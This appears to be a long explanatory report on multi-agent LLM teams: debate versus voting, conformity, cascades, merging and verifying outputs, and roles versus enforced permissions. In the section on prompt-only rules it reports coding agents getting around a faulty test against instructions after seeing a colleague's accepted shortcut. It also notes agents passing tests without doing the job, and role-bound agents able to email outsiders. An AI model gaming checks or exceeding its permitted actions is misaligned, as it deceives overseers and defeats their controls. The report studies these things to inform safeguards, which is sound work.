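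In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the gain from having several agents separately from the gain from letting them talk. They ran five agents on seven sets of questions and compared a vote taken before any discussion with one taken after the debate.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
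| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Most of the benefit came from voting, and longer debates did worse than short ones. With Qwen, voting's higher average came from arithmetic and school mathematics, while a two-round debate scored higher on common-sense questions, 85.7% to 83.0%.

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, it adds one to the matching count for every answer it has read, including its own.

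Suppose five agents each start with six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five first answers are right. An agent that reads them then has nine right counts out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five answers happen to be right, its share rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. Over many questions the rises and falls cancel. If *p*ₜ is an agent's chance of being right in round *t*, then

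expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁, given everything up to round *t* = *p*ₜ

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property applies to each agent separately, so the group's vote can still get worse. In the example, a vote on the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but a vote is right only 67.5% of the time, because all five agents have read the same answers and their errors have become correlated.

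The result assumes that agents only count answers, giving each the same weight and ignoring the reasons behind it. It also assumes that the agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. The second assumption always holds for copies of one model that all read each other. The first is a poor description of agents that can follow an argument, yet the agents' average accuracy in the experiments stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the result predicts. This would also happen if agents weighed arguments but were talked out of right answers as often as wrong ones.

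Accuracy can rise if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues made every agent that reached the right answer keep it, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This method requires an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. Two practical versions, which nudged agents towards the majority's answer, reached 75.2% and 75.8%, slightly below a plain vote.

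Training may supply some of the missing bias toward the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to state their confidence and consider the confidence of others. Expected accuracy then rises with each round if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. The researchers also generated ten first answers and started the debate from the five most varied, which raised the share of Qwen debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. On graduate-level science questions, debate with both changes scored 36.1% with Qwen and 35.2% with Llama, compared with 33.5% and 29.0% for a vote. However, the vote used only five answers, and on the broad MMLU test the lead was half a point or less. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports a similar upward drift in accuracy from training agents so that their criticism of the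 discussion favours the truth.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory, in which one response that fits the truth well raises the expected accuracy of the next round of debate. This doesn't contradict the first theory, whose agents can only count answers, because it assumes that agents can recognise a good one. Which theory applies depends on how real agents respond to each other.

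### Debate compared with reflecting alone

Debate gives an agent both new information and another attempt at the question, and the extra attempt alone might help. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In a control condition called reflection, each agent reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses.

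| Measure | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Changed answers already settled before the agent wrote any reasoning: debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same: reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

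The first two rows cover only questions whose reference answer wasn't a number and for which the software could read every agent's reply. Llama's gain of half a point could be chance. Debate was not clearly more accurate than reflection for Qwen or Gemma, but it was for Llama, mainly because reflecting alone made Llama's answers worse.

Debate makes agents agree more often overall, so some increase in unanimous wrong answers is expected. The increase still matters to a buyer who checks only the questions on which the agents disagree, because that buyer will miss more of the errors.

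The researchers also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94–99% were unanimous by the end of the debate, compared with about 36% when agents reflected alone. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three agents reflecting alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Someone who knows what one debater concluded therefore learns almost nothing more from the other two. This doesn't prove that discussion did harm, because a group that always ended in agreement would score exactly 1 even if discussion had improved its answers.

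When agents split two to one at the start of a discussion and ended it unanimous, they chose the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

To find out when agents changed their minds, Batra and colleagues made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, about half to two thirds already gave the new one at that point. Much of their written reasoning therefore came after the choice it appeared to explain. But the agents were responding to more than the number of others who gave each answer. With Qwen, the other agents' reasoning without the final answers had about twice as much effect on an agent as the answers alone.

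All three models are small and open, with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the study used one arrangement of three agents. Larger models may be harder to sway and better at spotting a good argument.

### Conformity

Conformity, when an agent changes its answer because others agree on a different one, can undo the benefit of having a strong agent in the group. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating than in a vote on their first answers. Seven did worse on MMLU, while six did better on school mathematics. Many of the differences were small, but the team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU.

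*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured conformity more directly. Four open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw six simulated colleagues' answers, without reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three colleagues chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers with those divided colleagues and 62.9% when all six colleagues agreed on one wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with divided colleagues and 51.5% when all six were right. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points, but the rate of helpful changes by only 19.

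This comparison exaggerates the difference. Half the colleagues in the baseline already supported the right answer, so six wrong colleagues were a bigger departure from it than six right ones. A direct comparison of 62.9% with 51.5% leaves a gap of 11 points. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder too, and a bare answer gives little help with a hard question. The models also differed greatly:

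| Model | Right answers given up when all colleagues were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all colleagues were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. The other three models were easier to mislead than to correct. Models that began with a wrong answer switched to a different wrong answer held by the group 56.8% of the time.

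Prompting the models to think more made them less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling when they should. When their peers were unanimously wrong, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate of harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, and asking the models to reconsider at the end reduced it to 41.2%. Both prompts also reduced helpful changes. Asking the models to reconsider cut these from 52.7% to 33.4% when their peers were unanimously right.

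Titles also influenced the models. When one of the divided colleagues had a title such as "team leader" or "research director", harmful changes rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and helpful ones fell from 32.7% to 30.4%. Qu et al. then increased the number of titled colleagues from one to five. The models became 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled colleagues' answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong, so they were hardly any better at resisting a wrong answer. Some of the increase must be ordinary conformity, because the colleagues without titles always took the other side, so each added title also added a supporter for the titled colleagues' answer.

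Batra and colleagues introduced the author of a message as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. In all three models, the record affected the author's influence more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. Giving the record more weight is sensible if the descriptions are true, but the agents had only the text to go on. An orchestrator that introduces a worker as "highly reliable on accounts" could therefore sway a discussion without any evidence for the claim.

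### Information cascades

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when every agent behaves sensibly. Suppose an orchestrator asks agents one after another whether the company can pay its debts, and the true answer is no. Each agent has its own evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first agent's evidence happens to be misleading, so it answers yes.
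2. The second agent's evidence is misleading too, and it also answers yes.
3. The third agent's evidence points to no. But it can see two yeses, each based on evidence as good as its own, so yes is the better bet.
4. The fourth agent can tell that the third would have said yes whatever its evidence was. It is therefore in the same position as the third, and it also answers yes.

Every later agent does the same. With twenty agents, a dozen or more may have evidence for no, yet all twenty answer yes. Economists call this an information cascade.

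The first two agents are both misled 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two agents start afresh. This assumes that an agent trusts its own evidence when it conflicts with a single earlier answer. A long sequence of agents therefore settles on the wrong answer in about 15.5% of cases (0.09/(0.09 + 0.49)). Adding more agents doesn't reduce this rate, but a vote among 101 such agents answering separately would almost never be wrong.

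This problem is less likely in debates where all the agents write their first answers before reading any than in chains or forums, where agents respond in turn. It also helps if agents pass on their evidence along with their answers. The fourth agent would then see two pieces of evidence for yes and one for no, add its own, and could start to change the group's answer.

### Facts that only one agent has

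Agents need to share evidence when none of them has enough alone. Suppose four agents must choose which of two companies a buyer should acquire. All four know the same three strengths of the first company. The second company has four strengths of equal weight, but each agent knows a different one. Without discussion, every agent sees three strengths against one and votes for the first company. Together they know of four strengths against three, so the second is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

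Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and let them talk before voting. It ran 400 discussions per model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts every agent had favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

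The models could therefore weigh the evidence once it was in one place, but the groups failed to bring it together or to give it enough weight when an agent shared it. Anthropic notes that human groups have the same problem. People tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and they don't press a fact that only they know once a consensus has formed.

Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter would help here but could do harm elsewhere. In another Anthropic test, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. An agent that readily believes the one colleague with new information will also tend to believe the one source that makes things up. The two cases differ in whether the other agents can check the claim.

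### What went wrong in 3,211 failed discussions

In the taxonomy by Pitre and colleagues, reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful discussions, but premature consensus, in which agents agree before examining the evidence, occurred in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. After agreeing prematurely, agents were nearly three times as likely as usual to start ignoring the results of their tools.

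Across the six sets of questions for which the researchers tracked majorities, the initial majority was wrong in 61% of discussions, and the group went on to reach the right answer in about a third of those. When the initial majority was right, the group lost the right answer about 9% of the time. The groups finished 17 percentage points more accurate than their initial majorities, a far larger gain than Batra and colleagues found. But some of these teams had tools, documents or a supervisor, and there was no control group of agents that worked alone for as long.

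The effect of discussion depended heavily on the type of question. On medical questions, where agents could consult textbooks, discussion changed a wrong answer to a right one in 56% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 0.4%. On ethical judgements, those figures were 3% and 12%. An agent can look up a drug's side effects and quote the page, but in an ethical discussion it has little to cite besides its own argument and the number of agents who agree.

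The researchers then compared set-ups on the same questions, changing one feature at a time. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed a correct minority and recovered less well after an agent had said it didn't know the answer. Adding a supervisor made groups switch back and forth less often but did not make them right more often. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

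Letting agents retrieve the source documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Models can seldom answer these questions from memory, so retrieval would presumably help a single agent a great deal too. The result supports giving agents sources before adding more agents, but it is weaker evidence of how well they discuss what they find.

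### When discussion helps

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the effect of a discussion into three parts:

gain over voting = right answers recovered from a minority + right answers that nobody had at first − right answers lost

Suppose a vote gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and at least one agent has the right answer on 12 of the other 30. If discussion recovers 4 of those 12, finds the right answer to 1 of the other 18, and makes 5% of the 70 right answers wrong, the net gain is 4 + 1 − 3.5, or 1.5 questions. If the vote had got 95 questions right, the same 5% rate would lose 4.75 of them, and discussion could correct at most 5 others. Discussion can therefore help more on hard questions. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that debate helped most on the tasks with the lowest accuracy and the most varied first answers.

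The first part of the gain depends on whether agents can recognise a correct minority answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo3 7B. They removed every mention of the answer from correct and incorrect explanations and matched the explanations for length. The correct explanations still moved both models further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did. So even small models respond to the content of an explanation as well as to the number of agents giving each answer, contrary to the assumption behind the level-accuracy result.

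Accuracy rose modestly, from 76.5% when the researchers applied their final judging step to the agents' first answers to 78.3% after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three. Some of this gain may have come from the extra time to think rather than from what the agents read. On one set of mathematics problems, OLMo groups had a correct minority answer on 3% to 6% of questions but still finished with lower accuracy than the initial vote. Zhao and colleagues conclude that debate isn't better than voting in general.

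Discussion has produced much larger gains on logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which agents must work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie and which one may do either. Three agents running on different models discussed the characters one at a time. With four characters, the group's solution was entirely correct 17% of the time before discussion and 69% afterwards. With eight, the rate rose from 3% to 36%.

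The starting figure of 17% is misleadingly low because the group voted on each character separately, which can produce a combination that no agent proposed. The average agent was right 35% of the time before discussion and 77% after, which is still a large improvement. Wu and colleagues did not test agents working alone for the same amount of time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from discussion. A second pass through the puzzle produced no significant further improvement.

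These puzzles suit discussion because an agent can check any proposed solution against the characters' statements. Even so, agents differed greatly in how well they resisted a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. Wu and colleagues found that the rare discussions in which a wrong majority gave way contributed most to the final score.

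For the buyer, debate is therefore most promising among agents that have read different documents. Before the discussion starts, each agent should write down its answer and any fact the others may not have seen. An agent that objects should cite the clause that mentions the guarantee, and the others should read it in the document. One or two rounds are probably enough, since later rounds mostly bring more agreement. The buyer should also keep the first answers, because they are the only independent ones.

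## How should the agents' outputs be checked and merged?

Whether the buyer's five agents debate or work alone, their outputs still have to become one report. Four common ways to do this are selecting one output, voting, writing a synthesis and integrating separate parts.

### Four ways of merging

Selection keeps one output and discards the rest. It works when at least one output is good as a whole and a verifier can identify it. A verifier is anything that judges an output on its merits rather than by how many agents support it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had agents write the smallest program they could for recognising handwritten digits. Software can measure a program's size and accuracy, so choosing the best attempt was easy. A team of four agents produced a 1,957-byte program with 99.4% accuracy, smaller than the best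 human solution.

There is no such measurement for ranking five finance reports. An agent asked to choose might prefer the best-written one, and asking each agent how confident it is doesn't help much. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only how far the run had gone. Choosing one report also discards any good chapters in the others.

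Voting works only when the answers are short enough to compare, such as a revenue figure, and the agents' errors are mostly independent. Voting counts answers without weighing the reasons for them, so four agents repeating a rumour outvote one that has read the contract.

In a synthesis, an agent reads all the outputs and writes a new text. This can combine the best material from each, but only if the writer notices where they conflict. For example, one chapter might treat a loan as paid off in March while another still deducts instalments on it. The synthesis might then read "the company has reduced its borrowing, with some repayments continuing". Anyone comparing the two chapters would see the contradiction, but a reader of the synthesis has no reason to suspect it. If two agents disagree about a number, the writer may give a figure in between that no source supports.

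Integration assembles different parts into one artefact, such as a program, a proof or a report. It can fail even when each part is sound, because the parts may not fit together. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Meta in which agents translated a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean, the language of the Fermat proof. Agents working on three chapters each wrote their own definition of the same object. When they noticed, they wrote a fourth definition for the chapters to share. One chapter never switched to it, because about 8,000 lines already depended on the old definition, so the agents proved that the two were equivalent.

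### Which verifiers depend least on the agents' judgement?

A verifier is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the agents' mistakes. Ranked by how little they rely on the agents' own judgement, the main kinds are:

1. **Proof checkers and tests.** Software runs the check, and the result is the same however persuasive the agents are. This holds only if the agents didn't write the test to suit their own work.
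2. **Comparison with original sources.** Anyone can look up whether the accounts contain the figure. Judgement comes in when the source needs interpreting, for example to decide whether a lease counts as debt.
3. **A reviewer from another model family.** It has different training, but models from different companies still share many errors.
4. **A reviewer running on the same model.** It has a fresh context and may catch slips, but it is likely to accept any mistake that the model tends to make.

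This order ranks the checks by independence, but a less independent check can sometimes be more useful. A reviewer running on the same model might notice that the report answers the wrong question, which a proof checker can't do.

Instructions matter most for the last two kinds. Anthropic warns that a verifier told only to check whether an output is good will approve whatever it receives. The buyer could instead ask a reviewer to confirm that every figure has a page reference, that the chapters use the same financial year, and that the debt total includes guarantees.

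The textbook project shows that reviewers running on the same model as the agents they check can help but still miss errors. All its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One reviewer checked each proposed change for mathematical accuracy and another for code quality, and a change needed approval from both. Gloeckle and colleagues credit the reviewers with keeping standards high, but the reviewers also approved two incorrect definitions of the Bender–Knuth involution, a difficult operation.

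### What a passed check leaves open

The broken definitions caused trouble because Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions match the textbook. Agents proved lemmas that followed from a broken definition, and when a broken definition made a lemma false, they left comments and counterexamples but didn't trace the problem back to the definition. All 340 target theorems and definitions eventually passed. The researchers checked key statements by hand but acknowledge that some may still not match the book.

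A statement can also be true only because it covers no cases. Suppose an agent formalising Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so Lean would accept a very short proof.

For the real theorem, Anthropic used a separate program, called a comparator, to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's community library. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and, according to Anthropic's timeline, had no gaps marked for later. In the 1,000-agent rerun, the designers supplied the 60 statements to prove, which Martin lists as the final theorem and 59 milestones. They also supplied the definitions those statements used, so the agents could not substitute easier ones. People still have to read the statement, but that is far easier than checking 13 million lines of proof.

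When nobody settles the statements first, a large public project can produce many proofs of the wrong ones. The website Left to Solve invites people to point their agents at a list of 45,232 open problems. Tom's Guide covered the results under the headline *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. According to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, thousands of proofs that passed the machine check still need further review, and many address the wrong mathematical question.

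Agents' results may also all be correct without answering the question. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt at P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, Lean had accepted 457 of the agents' lemmas. Maier argues that this count doesn't show progress towards the answer, since a lemma can be true without helping to settle the question.

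Tests guarantee less than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites, but it couldn't build every project, and the code it produced was slow. Carlini warns that passing every test seldom means the work is finished.

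The finance report has the same gap. A test that the listed debts add up to the stated total will pass if the loan guarantee is missing from both the list and the total.

### Four agents and one news article

Suppose the buyer asks all five agents for last year's revenue. Four answer $120 million and one answers $102 million. A vote gives $120 million, and a careless synthesis might give "between $100 million and $120 million".

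A better merge begins by asking each agent where its figure came from:

| Figure | Agents | Original source | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | 4 | One news article | The chief executive's forecast, made during the year |
| $102 million | 1 | The audited accounts | Revenue for the completed year |

There are five agents but only two sources, and the accounts are the better one. To see how much the counting matters, suppose that an article like this is right 90% of the time and audited accounts 99% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that one of the two figures is correct. Counting each source once, the odds are

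(0.9 × 0.01) : (0.1 × 0.99) = 1 : 11

so the accounts are right with a probability of about 92%. If the merge counts the article four times, as though four journalists had investigated separately, the odds become 66 to 1 in favour of the article. Giving the accounts more weight therefore isn't enough if the merge still counts agents.

The four matching answers establish that the article says $120 million. But only one agent has read the accounts, and it could have taken the figure from the wrong column or year. A second agent should therefore look up the figure in the accounts without knowing what the first one found.

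Counting documents can mislead too. If three newspapers print the same forecast from one press release, they count as one source. The merging agent should trace each claim back as far as it can and count the separate origins.

If the second reading confirms the figure, the report gives revenue as $102 million and cites the page of the accounts. It also notes that a news article reported a forecast of $120 million, so that the discrepancy doesn't puzzle the buyer later. The merging agent also lists the four agents that used the wrong figure, because any profit margin or growth rate they calculated from it needs correcting.

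### Methods that can overrule a majority

The revenue dispute is easy to settle because one source is clearly better. When agents disagree about reasoning, merging their answers requires judging the arguments, and this will sometimes lead to rejecting a majority that was right.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, direct the judgement to the points where lines of reasoning part. Their system, AgentAuditor, works as follows:

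1. Software splits each agent's solution into short steps.
2. It groups steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree. Agents share a branch for as long as they reason alike.
3. At each fork, a language model called the auditor sees the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better reasoning.
4. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer. It can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

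One example problem asks how many pizzas are needed for six friends who each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. One agent added the two kinds of slice together before converting them to pizzas, another counted the host as a seventh eater, and the third correctly answered six pizzas. The auditor only had to judge the two points where the agents differed, rather than three complete solutions.

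The researchers also trained the auditor on disputes with known answers, including cases where the majority was wrong, so that it would not simply follow the larger group.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the agents' behavior to decide when to reverse a majority vote. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and debated them for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. The researchers trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to reverse the vote, using 22 measurements of each debate, such as how often agents changed position, how many endorsements each side received, and whether the minority brought new evidence. GPT-4o supplied eight of the measurements, so the method still depends partly on a language model's judgment.

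Both studies also tested an ordinary language-model judge that read the full arguments and picked an answer.

| Questions | Method | Correct minorities recovered | Correct majorities overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 2.7% |
| School mathematics | Judge | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Competition mathematics | AgentAuditor | 81.8% | 8.3% |
| Competition mathematics | Judge | 72.7% | 16.7% |
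| Six mixed sets | Minority Sentinel | 22.3% | 1.8% |
| Six mixed sets | Judge | 40.0% | 18.4% |

The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the models and questions differ, and because He and colleagues count only two-to-one splits. Each competition percentage could also be based on as few as 11 or 12 problems.

Whether a method helps depends on how often the minority is right. If this happens in a share *m* of disputes, and the method recovers a share *r* of correct minorities and overturns a share *w* of correct majorities, then

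gain per dispute = *m* × *r* − (1 − *m*) × *w*

With *m* at 25.5%, a judge that recovers 40% of correct minorities must overturn less than 13.7% of correct majorities to beat the vote. The judge in He and colleagues' study overturned 18.4%, making 70 right reversals and 94 wrong ones, so it did worse than the vote. Minority Sentinel made 39 right reversals and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%.

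Even that small gain is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six sets, the gain fell from 1.71 points to 1.08. Seven of the nine wrong reversals came from science and technology questions, where a mistaken agent can keep arguing and raise new points just as a correct one would.

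AgentAuditor was much less reliable on general knowledge than on mathematics. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it raised accuracy from 29.8% to 34.2%. It changed the vote's answer in half of all disputes, but only 26% of its changes produced a right answer. Its published rates imply that it replaced about 23% of the vote's right answers in disputed cases with wrong ones, compared with about 7% on the trivia set TriviaQA. Presenting the branches in a different order changed 11.9% of its decisions on MuSiQue but hardly affected overall accuracy.

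A merging method that chooses among the agents' answers can't help when all of them are wrong, which was true of 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA. Improving what the agents read would therefore probably help the buyer more than improving how the team settles disagreements.

Both methods were trained on questions with known answers, and the buyer has few of those. But Yang and colleagues also tested their auditor without training it, and it beat the vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA. The buyer could have a reviewer work the same way. If two agents calculate cash flow identically until one deducts lease payments, the reviewer would check the lease payments in the accounts before rereading either chapter.

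### Merging shared code and documents

When agents build one program or document together, their disagreements appear as incompatible changes. Software teams dealt with this problem long before language models, and the large agent projects of 2026 mostly adopted their methods.

Each agent works on a separate copy, so an unfinished change can't disrupt the other agents. In the textbook project, which used about 30,000 agents over one week, the tools let each agent write only to its own branch. In Carlini's project, an agent also claimed a task by placing a small text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second agent choose another.

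Having each agent claim a task worked while there were many separate bugs to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, because all sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and the script could narrow it down further. This let each agent work on a different bug.

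Giving each file an owner prevents two agents from editing the same lines. In the finance report, each chapter could have one owner, and a single agent could keep a table of shared figures that all the chapters copy from. Ownership doesn't catch hidden conflicts between files, such as one file using dollars and another using cents.

A merge queue can catch some of these. It takes finished changes in order, combines each with the current version of the project, and runs the tests again before accepting it. A change that passed on Monday's version may fail on Thursday's, and it then goes back to the agent that wrote it. Carlini added automatic tests of this kind late in the project, after new features had begun to break old ones.

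The queue can become a bottleneck. The textbook project accepted 3,490 changes in about a week, or one every three minutes on average, through a queue that handled one at a time. Some changes waited so long that they no longer fitted the project when their turn came, and the agents that wrote them had to revise them and rejoin the queue. After several attempts, some agents gave up and reported the problem. The system then started new agents to deal with the reports, which made the queue longer.

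Gloeckle and colleagues suggest testing changes in batches. The project accepts a passing batch after a single test, and the software splits a failing batch to find the change that caused the failure. This works best when few changes fail. If each change has a 5% chance of failing, a batch of eight passes about 66% of the time. At 20%, it passes only 17% of the time, and the extra tests needed after splitting offset much of the saving.

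Version control also keeps every earlier state, so a team can undo a bad merge. This is much easier to do early, before other agents build on the merged work. But restoring an old file can't recall an email that an agent sent based on the bad version.

### A merging procedure

For the finance report, the buyer could combine these methods in the following order.

1. **Collect first answers separately.** Each agent submits its answer before it sees any other, and the software stores these answers unchanged. If the agents later debate, the buyer can see who changed position.
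2. **Attach sources.** Every figure and important claim comes with a document, a page and, where wording matters, a short quotation. The merging agent marks claims that share an origin and treats those without a source as unconfirmed.
3. **List the contradictions.** Before anyone writes a synthesis, an agent compares the outputs claim by claim, including the units, dates and definitions they use. The list names a person or agent responsible for settling each item, since the textbook agents recorded counterexamples to the broken definitions without anyone fixing them.
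4. **Run the checks.** Software redoes the arithmetic, and an agent that hasn't seen the disputed answers reads the original documents. A reviewer from another model family looks at questions of interpretation. When a figure changes, the agents recalculate everything that depends on it.
5. **Keep the dissent.** If one agent still disagrees and has evidence, the report includes its view and the evidence beside the main conclusion. The buyer may care more about a possible $5 million guarantee than about four agents' confidence that it doesn't exist.
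6. **Send unresolved points to a person.** A limit on the number of revisions keeps a writer and a reviewer from going back and forth indefinitely. When they reach it, the person receives both claims, their sources and the results of the checks, and may need to ask the company for a document that none of the agents has.

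## What roles and permissions should each agent have?

The buyer's merging procedure protects the report only if no agent can skip it. Suppose the orchestrator tells the debt worker, "You are a researcher. Do not contact anyone outside the team." This gives the worker a role, but if it has a tool for sending email, it can still email a supplier. Blocking the worker's messages at the mail server would prevent this regardless of its instructions.

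A role is a description of an agent's job, written into its context. A permission is an action the surrounding software lets the agent take. Agents usually follow their roles, but they can misread them, lose them when their context is summarized, or give other text more weight. Permissions still hold when this happens, because the software enforces them without relying on a language model to interpret them.

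### Rules that exist only in a prompt

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on 17 experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, covering six models and 20,111 pieces of submitted work. Coding agents had to pass a faulty automated test, under instructions that forbade getting around it but allowed them to report the fault. In one team experiment, 94% of agents broke the rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut that the grading system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work in the team's records.

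Some models resisted bad examples much better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted a violation. Warnings from agents that kept the rule limited the spread. Most of the experiments began with a planted violation, so they measure how a bad example spreads rather than how often agents break rules unprompted.

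Permissions can't replace every written rule. An agent that is blocked from editing a test may still write a program that passes the test without doing the job, and software can't easily prevent that.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as files, websites and tools. Resource limits are easier for software to enforce because it can check whether a folder is on a list, whereas a phrase like "sensitive data" may mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that users write their limits in plain language, a model turns these into a formal list, and the user checks the list before it takes effect. They leave testing the accuracy of the translation to future work.

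Earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Paliskara and colleagues also support enforcement. Safeguards helped in these tests when software could block an action, a message or an order.

### Do roles and hierarchy help?

The evidence for roles is much weaker. In Anthropic's game experiment, neither prescribed roles nor a chief executive made much difference, and Pitre and colleagues found no detectable effect of explicit roles on discussions. Having a leader helped agents share a token budget but didn't help them place group orders. Naming an agent leader probably helps only if that agent has information or a decision rule that the others lack.

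Hierarchy can discourage useful objections. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a junior crew member may fail to challenge a captain's mistake. A senior person may also leave out details that the junior one needs. The proposal suggests that agents could have both problems, since developers train models to follow instructions. For example, the debt worker might notice that the orchestrator has the wrong financial year and use it anyway. Experiments in which agents followed colleagues with impressive titles are consistent with this, but the proposal does not test it.

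In another study, Anthropic built a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team whose agents had different roles. These teams found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. One possible reason is that an agent responsible for one part of a job gives less weight to the consequences of the whole job. But a team differs from a single agent in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the roles caused the difference.

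Roles are still useful for dividing the work. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes company teams that keep a written roster of people and agents and what each one owns. One engineering team found that the roster made it easier to see who was responsible for a task, and the team added a release manager agent when the project became more complex. This is a company's account of its own practice, without a comparison group.

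### Identity, least privilege and expiry

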